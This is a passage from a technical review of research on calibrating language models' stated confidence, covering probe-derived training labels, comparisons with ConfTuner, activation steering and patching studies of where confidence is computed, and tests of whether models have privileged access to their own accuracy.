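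The ranking is therefore the main cause of the better calibration, but the probe's values also helped. When used with the probe's ranking, they lowered the ECE on unfamiliar questions from 0.145 to 0.113. They also accounted for more than half of the gain in AUROC. Part of the reason may be that so many accuracy labels are at or near 100 that mapping the probe's ranking onto them erases many distinctions at the top of the ranking.

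Each hybrid kept the training responses of the student whose ranking it used. The coherence filter can pick different responses when the labels differ, so any effect of those differences is counted as an effect of the ranking.

### Where the gain comes from

Xi and colleagues sorted the 3,000 unfamiliar test questions by how often the four students answered them correctly. The students were right less than 5% of the time on 1,668 questions, which made up 56% of the total but accounted for 92% of the Brier score gap between the student trained on pure accuracy labels and the hybrid with the probe's ranking. On these questions, the accuracy student stated an average confidence of 29% and the hybrid 18%, though fewer than 1% of the answers were right. The accuracy student was slightly better on questions the students usually got right.

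This is evidence against sampling noise as the explanation. Li and colleagues, arguing for ConfTuner, object to labels from repeated sampling partly because sampling adds random noise. But the noise in an accuracy label is largest for questions the model gets right about half the time, where the two students had almost the same Brier score. For a question the model never gets right, the label has no noise because every sample gets the same grade.

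The accuracy student had trouble with such questions even in training. Of 1,000 training questions that Xi and colleagues checked, 104 had an accuracy below 5%, so the student's labels for them were close to zero. Its average stated confidence missed those labels by 27 points, while the students with the probe's ranking missed their own labels by 14.

### What a student can learn

Xi and colleagues suggest that a probe's scores work better as labels because they are easier to learn. A probe computes its score from the hidden state, so a student with similar hidden states can learn to compute it too. Empirical accuracy also reflects differences between questions that the hidden state does not encode. The student can only memorise those differences for each training question, which does not help it on new ones.

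Suppose two training questions produce nearly the same hidden state, but the model always gets one right and the other wrong. Their accuracy labels are 100 and 0, while a good probe gives both about 50. On a new question with a similar hidden state, a student trained on the probe's labels states a confidence of about 50. A student trained on the accuracy labels minimizes its training loss by writing 100 half the time and 0 the other half. Its stated confidence also averages 50, but only half of the answers it marks 100 are right.

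The correlations in the last column of the hybrid table support this account, since students reproduced their own labels more closely when the labels had the probe's ranking. The correlations also suggest that memorising had only a small effect. A student that had memorised its accuracy labels would have matched them well on the training questions and poorly only on new ones.

The student trained on sample agreement provides stronger evidence, in my reading of the numbers the strongest in the study.

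On the 20% of TriviaQA test questions where agreement and the probe differed most, the student's stated confidence was on average 41.5 points from the agreement label but only 12.6 points from the probe's score, which the student had never been given. Agreement can be far too low when the model words a correct answer in several ways, and the student did not learn that error.

Theory offers some backing. Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation*, bound a student's error by the sum of three main terms: the error of the labels' source, how poorly the student fits the labels, and the complexity of the labels for that student. The last term grows with

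complexity = Yᵀ K⁻¹ Y

where Y is the list of labels, here between −1 and 1, and K is a table of how similar the student's network treats each pair of examples. If two examples have a similarity of 0.9, giving both the label 1 has a complexity of about 1.05. Giving one 1 and the other −1 has a complexity of 20. A less accurate source can therefore yield a lower bound if it gives similar examples similar labels. The bound concerns classification errors in simplified networks, so it makes the learnability account plausible without testing it.

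In the models of Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, by contrast, a student trained on another model's predictions converges to the same solution as one trained on the true labels. The predictions only remove random variation from the labels, so the student converges faster. If that holds here, the student trained on accuracy would catch up given enough training questions, and the probe's advantage would be that its student needs fewer of them. Xi and colleagues trained on 10,000 responses for two passes, which isn't enough to show whether it would catch up. The proof also doesn't cover training by imitation, which has a different optimum.

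The learnability account has two other weak points. The hybrid experiment covers only Qwen. The students also started from the base version of the model, while the probe read the reasoning version, so the account assumes that the two encode the relevant information in much the same way.

### Multiple-choice questions with shuffled options

The MMLU experiment with shuffled options also included a student trained on accuracy labels. A model can get these questions right by guessing. Each sampled training answer had its own random order of options, and each test question appeared in four orders, with the correct option in a different position each time. MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, was the unfamiliar set.

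| Qwen3-14B student | ECE, MMLU | AUROC, MMLU | ECE, MMLU-Pro | AUROC, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy labels | 0.109 | 0.783 | 0.130 | 0.773 |
| Probe labels | 0.023 | 0.854 | 0.058 | 0.843 |

The accuracy label again estimated the model's accuracy better, with an error of 0.066 compared with 0.255 for the probe, but it again trained the worse-calibrated student. A single run on Ministral showed the same pattern, with an ECE of 0.113 after training on accuracy labels and 0.027 after training on probe labels.

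Shuffling the options moved the accuracy student's confidence twice as much as the probe student's (a standard deviation of 0.072 compared with 0.036, after removing sampling noise). Even with an identical prompt, the accuracy student's confidence varied by 0.198 between repeated samples, compared with 0.088 for the probe student. The original model's stated confidence hardly changed with the order of the options, but only because it was near 90% for almost every answer.

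The instability looks much like the scatter that imitation should produce. On questions where the model's usual answer depended on the order of the options, the students were right about 45% of the time. The accuracy student's average stated confidence was 51%, closer to the truth than the probe student's 62%, but its individual confidences were spread too widely around that average. On questions the students got right between 35% and 65% of the time, its Brier score was 0.387, worse than the probe student's 0.276.

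### Confident misconceptions

Neither label helped much when the model chose the same wrong answer in every ordering of the options. The accuracy student's training labels were near zero for questions that the model always got wrong, but the student still could not recognise new errors of this kind. It stated 65% confidence on them, hardly less than the probe's 67% or the probe student's 69%. On training questions that the model never answered correctly, the probe averaged 71%.

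Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found a similar weakness in other models. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 further samples were all wrong and meant the same thing. They trained one probe to distinguish correct answers from self-consistent errors and another to distinguish them from inconsistent errors. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the probes' AUROCs were 0.79 for self-consistent errors and 0.93 for inconsistent ones, so the hidden states do contain some signal of self-consistent errors, but a weaker one. Across Qwen2.5 and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters, larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones.

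One possible reason comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which finds that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling learned associations, not whether its output is true. A false association learned in training produces much the same internal processing as a fact.

A second model can help detect a model's errors because different models tend to make different mistakes. When Tan and colleagues added a probe on Qwen2.5-14B's hidden states as it processed Llama's answers, the AUROC for detecting Llama's self-consistent errors rose from 0.79 to 0.85. Scores that draw on both models would be more accurate labels, but if the learnability account is right, Llama could learn only the part of those scores that its own hidden states support.

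### Ranking answers to the same question

A probe can supply good labels even if it is poor at choosing between answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example of two questions with ten answers each. For the first question, nine answers are right and all ten get a score of 1. For the second, one answer is right and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC over all 20 answers is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) draws the same distinction and notes that weighting votes by confidence works only if the scores differ between answers to the same question.

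On Qwen, the probe's within-question AUROC ranged from 0.743 on TriviaQA to 0.561 on SimpleQA-Verified. Its pooled AUROC was 0.650, about the same as the 0.637 from counting how often the model gave each answer. On Ministral, counting did better than the probe (0.669 compared with 0.637).

The way Xi and colleagues built their probe may explain part of this weakness. They trained it on answers to many different questions and read the hidden state before the answer appeared. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question and read the hidden state after the answer. Their probe ranked answers to a question better than any score based on output probabilities, with an average relative improvement of 40%. The practical gain was smaller. When used to choose among 1,000 sampled answers, the probe was right on 23.7%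 of questions, compared with 22.0% for a majority vote.

The probe's weak ranking of answers to the same question does little harm to Probe-SD, because the training set has one response per question and only the ranking between questions matters. On Ministral, averaging the probe's scores over each question even lowered the ECE, from 0.105 to 0.050 on EntityQuestions and from 0.161 to 0.084 on NQ-open. Averaging removes the probe's weak distinctions between answers and also gives a slightly better estimate of the question's accuracy.

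### ConfTuner and the choice of loss

The students in these comparisons all learned by imitation. ConfTuner instead trains with a squared error, which does not reward alternating between extremes, but its labels are grades of single answers, which are far noisier than the share of 20 answers that were right. Even so, on the unfamiliar sets its ECE was 0.125, much closer to Probe-SD's 0.113 than to the accuracy student's 0.227, and its AUROC was 0.815, higher than Probe-SD's 0.783.

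Neither advantage is uniform across the three sets:

| Test questions | ECE, ConfTuner | ECE, Probe-SD | AUROC, ConfTuner | AUROC, Probe-SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | 0.079 | 0.090 | 0.899 | 0.881 |
| NQ-open | 0.185 | 0.137 | 0.777 | 0.796 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.109 | 0.113 | 0.769 | 0.671 |

Probe-SD's lower average ECE comes entirely from NQ-open, and most of ConfTuner's lead in AUROC comes from SimpleQA-Verified, where it answered only 5% of questions correctly. Probe-SD also lost its lead in ECE when it started from the reasoning model, as ConfTuner did. Its average ECE was then 0.135 and its AUROC 0.774, both worse than ConfTuner's.

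Graded outcomes can therefore train a well-calibrated model without a probe, and accuracy labels may do worse partly because the model is trained to imitate them. Training on the same accuracy labels with the tokenized Brier score would show how much imitation contributes, but Xi and colleagues report no such run.

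## Interventions inside the network

Training can make a model's stated confidence match an internal signal of correctness without making the stated confidence depend on that signal. A probe can show that the hidden states contain the signal, but not whether the model uses it when stating its confidence. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden states while the model is running and check whether the stated confidence changes too.

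### Steering and patching

*Steering* adds a vector to a hidden state:

h′ = h + αv

The vector *v* is usually the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of examples, such as answers given with high and with low confidence. The number α scales *v*. If adding *v* raises the stated confidence and subtracting *v* lowers it, the stated confidence depends on something in that direction.

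*Activation patching* copies a hidden state from one run into another. In a common version, researchers run the model normally, run it again with part of the prompt damaged, and then repeat the damaged run with one hidden state restored from the normal run. The result is usually given as a recovery:

recovery = (patched − damaged) / (normal − damaged)

If the model states 85% confidence normally, 5% with the damage and 25% after patching, then patching restores 20 of the 80 points lost, a recovery of 25%. A high recovery means this one state is enough to restore most of the confidence. Ablation replaces a state with an average over many examples to test whether the model needs that state.

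Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that patching results are easy to misread. At the last token before the confidence number, for example, the final layer's hidden state directly determines the output, so copying the hidden state from a late layer there just copies a nearly finished number.

### Confidence stored beside the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, investigated when a model computes its confidence. They gave Gemma 3 27B a TriviaQA question and the model's own earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request to pick one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, after which the model named a class. A token's hidden state can draw only on earlier tokens, so the state at the line break cannot reflect the request that follows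 it. (The prompt did open by announcing an earlier answer, which may hint at an evaluation.)

Steering at the line break raised and lowered the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon also changed it, mostly at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect, although a probe could decode confidence from the hidden state there.

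Patching gave similar results. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with averages, confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the line break's hidden state at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the confidence, compared with −1.4% for the next token. They also copied line-break states between questions. Confidence in a high-confidence answer fell when the copied state came from a low-confidence answer, but not when it came from another high-confidence answer.

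To trace the route, Kumaran and colleagues blocked some tokens from reading others. When no later token could read the last token of the answer, the chosen class changed in 50% of cases. When only the line break could read it, the class changed in 20%. So the line break passes on much of what the model uses, but not all of it. They conclude that the model evaluates its answer while producing it, stores the result nearby and retrieves that result when asked. Patching and swapping also worked at the line break in Qwen2.5-7B and in the reasoning model Magistral Small. In Magistral, ablating the line break's state had no effect, probably because the reasoning text held the same information.

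The state stored at the line break contains more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the line-break state explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues call this a richer evaluation of the answer, but Gemma's stated confidence was less accurate at separating correct from incorrect answers than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

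### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted one linear probe to predict a model's empirical accuracy on a question and another to predict its stated confidence. They then compared the two probes' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

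That figure alone is weak evidence. Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Two probes can also give identical scores from perpendicular directions if the features they read always rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar therefore removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy and refitted the confidence probe, which retained 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. When they removed the confidence directions instead, the accuracy probe retained 72% to 96% of its explanatory power. This is better evidence that the two signals are mostly separate, with some overlap at certain layers.

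The relationship between the directions also depended on the prompt. When Miao and Ungar computed each direction as a difference between group averages, the cosine between them reached +0.26 if the model only had to rate its confidence, and −0.63 if it also had to solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination". However, the combined prompt asked for the confidence first, and they measured the hidden states before the model had written anything, so written reasoning can't have caused the difference.

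They then used the two signals to correct the stated confidence without changing the model's weights:

1. A probe estimates the model's accuracy on the question.
2. A curve fitted on other questions gives the steering strength that produces that confidence on average.
3. The model states its confidence with that amount of steering, in a separate run from the one that solves the problem.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, this cut the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B, and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. These ECEs compare the average of 50 stated confidences with the accuracy of 50 attempts, so they are not comparable with ECEs based on single answers.

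The method works because the probe supplies an accurate confidence estimate and steering makes the model state it. Researchers could use the same steering to make the model state an inaccurate one. The steering vector also came from prompts that dictated a confidence level, for example by telling the model to stay below 20 on most problems. The direction may therefore represent how confident the model has been told to sound rather than the model's own estimate of its confidence, even though it reliably controls the output. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, an earlier paper by Ji, Yu and colleagues, likewise found that a single direction governs how uncertain a model sounds, and that how uncertain it sounds correlates only moderately with how much its answers vary in meaning.

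### Components that inflate confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that produce high confidence in wrong answers. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer a question and then rate the answer from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, they replaced it in the conversation with the correct one and measured how much the model's preference for high numbers over low ones changed. They searched for the responsible components in cases where this preference fell sharply.

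The 3,000 most important connections between components, out of more than 500,000, reproduced at least 70% of the effect. Removing them reduced the preference for high numbers by 74% to 79%. The main components were in the middle and late layers, and about eight of the top ten were the same across question sets.

A control on Qwen tested whether these components respond to correctness. For example, the model had wrongly given Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect". Zhao and colleagues tried four kinds of replacement:

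| Replacement answer | Example | Mean change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct, different wording | political leader | −8.24 |
| Wrong but plausible | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated | board game | −8.68 |

A wrong answer lowered confidence almost as much as the right one. The components seem to respond to whether the answer is the one the model gave, whether or not it is true. This applies to the cases that Zhao and colleagues selected, where the correct answer lowers confidence. In cases where the correct answer raises confidence, the ten most important components were all different, so another part of the network may respond to correctness.

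Steering the top ten components reduced overconfidence. On PopQA, the best setting cut the ECE from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama and from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen. The reductions on MMLU were smaller, from 0.171 to 0.074 for Llama and from 0.281 to 0.188 for Qwen. Steering may mostly have rescaled the models' confidence. Platt scaling, which only rescales confidence, had a lower ECE than steering in all four cases where Zhao and colleagues compared them. They report no AUROC, so it isn't clear whether steering improved how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

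### Where the three accounts agree

These findings could describe successive stages of one process, in which the model stores an evaluation beside its answer, later layers turn it into a number, and some of the components involved push that number up. If so, the near-separation of accuracy and stated confidence would explain why useful information in the hidden states fails to reach the output. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) adds some support. Its linear probes on the tokens between the answer and the confidence begin to separate wrong confident answers from right ones in the middle layers, so information about errors is present close to where the model writes its confidence.

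Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored evaluation as a sophisticated judgment of the answer, while Zhao and colleagues describe a mechanism largely insensitive to truth. They can both be partly right, because stated confidence can depend heavily on the answer but only weakly on whether it is correct. Gemma's stated confidence contains some information about correctness, with an AUROC of 0.71. Zhao and colleagues studied much smaller models, using answers chosen for being confidently wrong.

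It is harder to resolve the conflict over whether models take their own answer into account when they state confidence. *ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2025) attributes overconfidence mainly to their failure to do so. Zhao and colleagues cite this as consistent with their results, but in their experiment changing the answer sharply lowered the confidence. Damaging the answer also sharply lowered Gemma's confidence. Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of cases and how unusual the replacement answers were. Miao and Ungar's results can't settle it, because their models rated their confidence without having answered, so there was no stored evaluation of an answer to retrieve.

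### Patching a trained model

The findings above concern models before confidence training. For models trained on a probe's scores, the main evidence comes from *Making LLMs Say What They Know*. Its PT-CSFT method recovered most of the probe's discrimination in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Cacioli patched the hidden state at the confidence token and reports a 91% effect "forward" and 89% in "reverse". This probably means that copying the trained model's state into the original model moved the original's confidence 91% of the way to the trained value, and that copying in the other direction undid 89% of the change.

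Patching a token in the middle of the question had no effect beyond chance. The effect of patching the confidence token grew almost steadily with layer depth (rank correlation 0.976). Cacioli also reports that 83% of answers stayed the same. If the model states its confidence after the answer, patching the confidence token can't change the answer, so the other 17% may reflect differences between the two models.

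Cacioli takes these results as support for the routing explanation, under which training repaired the route to the confidence token, but notes that the experiments do not trace the effect to specific components. *Function vectors as a model diffing tool* shows that such a search is possible. It patched activations between a model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice and the original model, and narrowed the effect of the fine-tuning to 17 attention heads. Copying activations into those heads made 27 of 36 responses safe, compared with 3 for the fine-tuned model and 30 for the original.

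The high percentages are less informative than they look, because a late-layer state at that token already contains most of the finished number. The steady increase with depth is also expected as the model computes the number. For this reason, Kumaran and colleagues treat the near-complete recovery at their final colon as expected and rely on the earlier effect at the line break. A comparable result for PT-CSFT would require patching earlier tokens, near the answer.

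### Changes after reinforcement learning

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* examines an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after reinforcement learning with a reward equivalent to RLCR's. Training cut the model's ECE from 0.383 to 0.049. Before training, the hidden state at the confidence token led to high numbers in the final layers whether the answer was right or wrong. After training, it led to low numbers for many wrong answers.

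The internal representations seemed to change little. The study compared them using centered kernel alignment, which measures whether two models place the same examples in similar positions relative to one another. The score stayed close to 1, its maximum, at every layer. In a word-by-word comparison, the model's output changed most at the confidence digit. The paper concludes that training sharpened an existing structure, which fits Cacioli's account. But centered kernel alignment mostly reflects the largest differences between hidden states, so a small new signal could affect the stated confidence while barely changing the score.

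The patching results seem to contradict Cacioli's. Patching the hidden state at the confidence digit had almost no effect, while patching random tokens in the reasoning had a larger one. This may be partly because a language model generates each token from the hidden state at the token before it, so a patch at the digit would come too late to change it. The paper treats the result as suggestive and proposes that the model assembles its confidence across the reasoning and states it only at the end. That is compatible with Cacioli's result, because information gathered earlier still has to pass through the state that produces the number.

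### Would a new difficulty predictor pass the same tests?

PT-CSFT's patching results don't show whether training repaired a route from the model's internal signals of correctness to its stated confidence or taught it a new way to predict difficulty. Training could have taught the model a rule about question types, such as stating 30% for every question about minor cultural awards. The resulting estimate would also have to reach the confidence token, so copying the trained model's state at that token into the original model would lower the original's confidence, and copying in the other direction would raise the trained model's. This effect would also grow with depth. A patch in the middle of the question could easily do nothing if the model forms its estimate later or spreads it over many tokens.

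Researchers could test this directly by training the same model to predict difficulty, using ratings that another model assigns from the question text alone, and then repeating the patching. If the results were again near 90%, the original figures would not be evidence for a repaired route. Cacioli's shuffled-label control on Gemma can't replace this test, because its labels had no useful pattern to learn.

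The best experiment for separating the two explanations would hold the question fixed. Researchers would choose two answers to the same question, such as Glasgow and York, that a probe on the original model scores very differently. In the trained model, they would copy the hidden state just after one answer into the run with the other, in the middle layers, before the model has formed its confidence number. An estimate based only on the question would be the same in both runs, so copying it would change nothing. If the stated confidence moved towards the probe's score for the copied answer, and moved much less when the same test was run on the original model, training would have strengthened a route by which information about the answer itself affects the stated confidence.

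The two answers also differ in wording, so the experiment needs, as a control, swaps between answers with different wording but similar probe scores. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the probe on Qwen3-14B mostly separated questions the model could answer from those it could not. Training could repair a path from that signal to the stated confidence without making the confidence depend on the particular answer.

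A model trained to state its confidence may be using an existing internal signal of correctness, or it may have learned which types of questions are hard. Distinguishing the two requires changing the model's knowledge while keeping the questions the same. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes training a LoRA adapter to produce confidence on one checkpoint of a model and attaching it to other checkpoints, which could be used for this test. The adapter transferred successfully when it used each checkpoint's own output matrix. On questions that a later checkpoint has learned to answer, an adapter that uses the model's internal signal should give higher confidence than before, while one that has learned which questions are hard should still give low confidence.

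## What the trained confidence follows on unfamiliar questions and across models

A trained model's stated confidence could come from its internal state or from having learned which kinds of question it gets wrong. One test is to give it questions very different from those in training, where what it learned about its weak subjects should help little. Another is to train a second model on the same data. If the second model predicts the first one's mistakes equally well, predicting them doesn't require anything that only the first model has.

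### Accuracy nearby, concentration further away

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. The models picked an option directly, without writing out any reasoning, so the probability they gave to the correct option served as their accuracy on that question. Yax and colleagues also measured how concentrated the probabilities were, whichever option was correct:

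concentration = 1 − H / ln M

Here *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the *M* options. Concentration is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if a single option has all the probability. If a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, the concentration is 0.88. The accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it is not.

The training used LoRA and a linear readout on the last layer to minimise the squared error between the readout and the original model's accuracy. The readout resembles a probe, but the training also changed the model's hidden states. The model never writes this confidence as text, and it can no longer answer questions when the LoRA matrices are active.

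Yax and colleagues tested the models on subjects left out of training, such as ophthalmology for the medical questions and philosophy for the science set. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 for percentages that the untrained models wrote to 0.73 for the trained readout. The change in format may explain some of the increase. The study therefore shows what a network can learn about its own accuracy, but not how much of that the network would state in words.

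The 0.73 does not show how results differed between subjects. On the held-out medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was high on many questions where it firmly preferred a wrong option, and never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. On held-out arithmetic, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with concentration.

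Yax and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the distance between training and test questions. The held-out arithmetic questions were multiplications by a one-digit number, and the training set contained harder multiplications as well as additions and subtractions of the same size. Ophthalmology has no such close neighbours. They tested the idea by running every trained model on every dataset:

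| Training questions | Test questions | Correlation with accuracy minus correlation with concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Held-out arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Science and medicine | −0.14 |
| Science or medicine | All datasets | −0.13 |

Models trained on arithmetic stated confidence that followed accuracy on arithmetic questions and concentration everywhere else. For individual questions too, the less similar in meaning a test question was to its 100 nearest training questions, the closer the confidence was to concentration rather than accuracy (correlation 0.49).

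On science and medicine questions, the models' confidence at first followed concentration in both the training and test sets. With more training, it came to follow accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but on the test questions it stayed closer to concentration than to accuracy. This looks like memorising, which Xi and colleagues also suspect in student models trained on accuracy labels.

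### First-person and third-person readings

Yax and colleagues describe confidence that follows concentration as first-person self-knowledge. The model reads from its own state how firmly it prefers one option, which it can do for any question on any subject. Confidence that follows accuracy is third-person knowledge. The model learns from its record how well it does on certain questions, as an outside observer could, and that record provides little information about other subjects.

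The high confidence in firmly held errors can arise without a flaw in the training. Suppose a model's stated confidence can depend only on how concentrated its answer probabilities are, and that when it gives one option 97%, that option is correct four times in five. Its average accuracy on such questions is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.78. Stating 78% for all of them, including the fifth that it gets wrong, minimizes squared error. When its probabilities are evenly spread over four options, the error is lowest if it states 25%, which would explain why the confidence never went lower. The probe and student models of Xi and colleagues had the same weakness on multiple-choice questions.

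The last layer holds the answer probabilities in almost finished form, so a readout there might pick up their concentration without the model assessing anything. To test this, Yax and colleagues retrained all the models with the readout in the middle of the network. The confidence's average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, but on science and medicine it still followed concentration more closely than accuracy, by 0.13. On arithmetic, accuracy's advantage over concentration fell from 0.27 to 0.02. The readout can therefore pick up concentration without the final layers, but it apparently needs them to follow accuracy on arithmetic.

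The third-person reading is less convincing for arithmetic. A model could learn from a record of past performance that it is bad at multiplication, but this would not easily produce a correlation of 0.99 across individual questions that are all multiplications by one digit. However, the right option in arithmetic can be worked out, and these models trained on 108,000 calculations, so they may have learned to calculate better than the original model and so to recognise its wrong choices. The loss of the effect at the middle layer would also fit this explanation, since half a network has fewer layers to calculate with.

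The evidence for the first-person reading is also incomplete. How firmly a model answers may be predictable from the question, because obscure topics tend to produce scattered answers in any model. This study doesn't include a comparison with another model trained to predict the same values, which would be needed to show that the confidence depends on the model's own state.

### From trivia to mathematics

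Xi and colleagues tested Probe-SD on a more extreme change of subject. They trained their Qwen3-14B student only on trivia questions, then gave it MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, without further adjustment.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated | 94.4% | 0.045 | 0.638 |
| Original model, probe fitted on TriviaQA | 94.4% | 0.398 | 0.864 |
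| Student trained without new numbers, stated | 89.7% | 0.081 | 0.718 |
| Probe-SD student, stated | 90.4% | 0.053 | 0.872 |

(The first two rows cover only the 70% of responses in which the original model wrote its confidence in a readable format.)

The ranking carried over to mathematics. Probe-SD's stated confidence separated right from wrong solutions about as well as the trivia probe did, and much better than the confidence of a student trained the same way on the original numbers. Knowing which trivia subjects the model is weak in could not have helped with this.

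The probe's scale did not carry over to mathematics. With an accuracy of 94% and an ECE of 0.398, its scores must have averaged around 55%. Xi and colleagues attribute this to fitting the probe on data where the model was right 73% of the time. The student's low ECE means that its average confidence was within about five points of its accuracy, so on mathematics it was not simply reproducing the score the old probe would have given. It may have kept stating high numbers, as models usually do, and lowered them for doubtful solutions. High numbers happen to be right on a test where nine in ten solutions are correct, so the result is little evidence of calibration on harder problems.

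The ranking might also come from cues in the student's own text. A struggling model tends to write longer reasoning and hesitate more, whatever the subject. On the factual datasets, Xi and colleagues fitted a classifier to the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations, the stated confidence and the token probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.858 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.948 for the probe, and 0.697 on the unfamiliar sets, compared with about 0.81. These surface features were clearly only part of the explanation on those datasets. They may matter more in mathematics, where solutions are long, but the paper doesn't report this comparison for MATH-500.

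### Facts that no one else could know

Questions on a new subject still contain general signs of difficulty, so a stricter test changes what the model knows. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) did this with invented facts to check a training method called ESMA (Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment).

ESMA makes many copies of a model and adds a little random noise to the weights of each. Every copy answers a set of questions and, in separate conversations, says "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it knows the answers. For each question, a copy earns one point if its answer is right and another if its "Yes" or "No" matches whether the answer was right. A copy therefore gains nothing by giving wrong answers on purpose and saying "No". ESMA then moves the original weights towards those of the copies that scored best, and repeats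 the process.

Park and colleagues measure the result with a quantity from psychology:

d′ = z(share of "Yes" when right) − z(share of "Yes" when wrong)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If a model says "Yes" on 70% of the questions it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong, d′ is 0.524 + 0.524, or about 1.05. A model whose replies are unrelated to its accuracy scores 0, however often it says "Yes". On TriviaQA, ESMA raised the d′ of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.20 to 0.93.

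For the check, they first fine-tuned the same model on half of the question–answer pairs in FictionalQA, a dataset about events that never happened. Its accuracy rose from 1.5% to 51.6%, presumably because it could now answer the half it was trained on, but its d′ was still only 0.20. They then trained it with ESMA on TriviaQA questions alone, and d′ on the fictional questions rose to 0.65.

The model had never been trained to judge its knowledge of these events, and its original training could not have indicated which ones it would know. If the studied and unstudied questions were of the same kinds, a rule about difficult topics could not separate them, so the trained "Yes" or "No" must depend on something that the fine-tuning left in this particular model.

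The trained confidence need not follow an assessment of the answer. The fine-tuning showed the model the questions as well as the answers, so its confidence may reflect familiarity with a question it had studied. Park and colleagues use invented events to rule out familiarity from the original training, but this doesn't rule out familiarity from the fine-tuning. A model that recognises a studied question is still using its own state, though more crudely than if it checked whether it could recall an answer.

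The rise in d′ also overstates the improvement. After ESMA, the replies matched the model's actual performance on 49.0% of the fictional questions, down from 53.9% before. A model with the same accuracy that always said "No" would have scored 48.9%. The trained model must therefore have said "No" to nearly everything, so the d′ of 0.65 depends on very few "Yes" replies. ESMA seems to have taught the model to distinguish studied facts somewhat, but it also made the model deny almost all of its new knowledge of this material.

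### Asking a second model

The other design keeps the same questions and changes the predictor. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used it to study whether language models have *privileged access*, which is information about their own states that they can use and an outside observer can't obtain. They count a model's report about itself as introspection if the report is correct and a stronger model, given the first model's training data, would not make it.

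Researchers fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether its reply to a prompt would be an even number or what the reply's second character would be. They then trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour, and had both models predict the first model's replies to new tasks. Llama-3-70B predicted its own replies 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, although GPT-4o was generally more capable.

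This is good evidence that some models can predict some of their own replies better than other models can, but it doesn't show that they can predict whether those replies are correct. A model could find the second character of its reply by starting to compute the reply, but computing a reply doesn't show whether it is true. Binder and colleagues also found the advantage only on simple tasks, and not when the prediction required reasoning about long outputs, such as a story. The training did not improve performance on related tasks that call for self-awareness.

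A more recent application of the test found no advantage for self-prediction. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. They also trained each model on the other's data. Training improved the predictions, including on prompts from new sources, but neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could predict it. A model can therefore learn to predict its own behaviour accurately without having privileged access to it.

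### Correctness as a skill that models share

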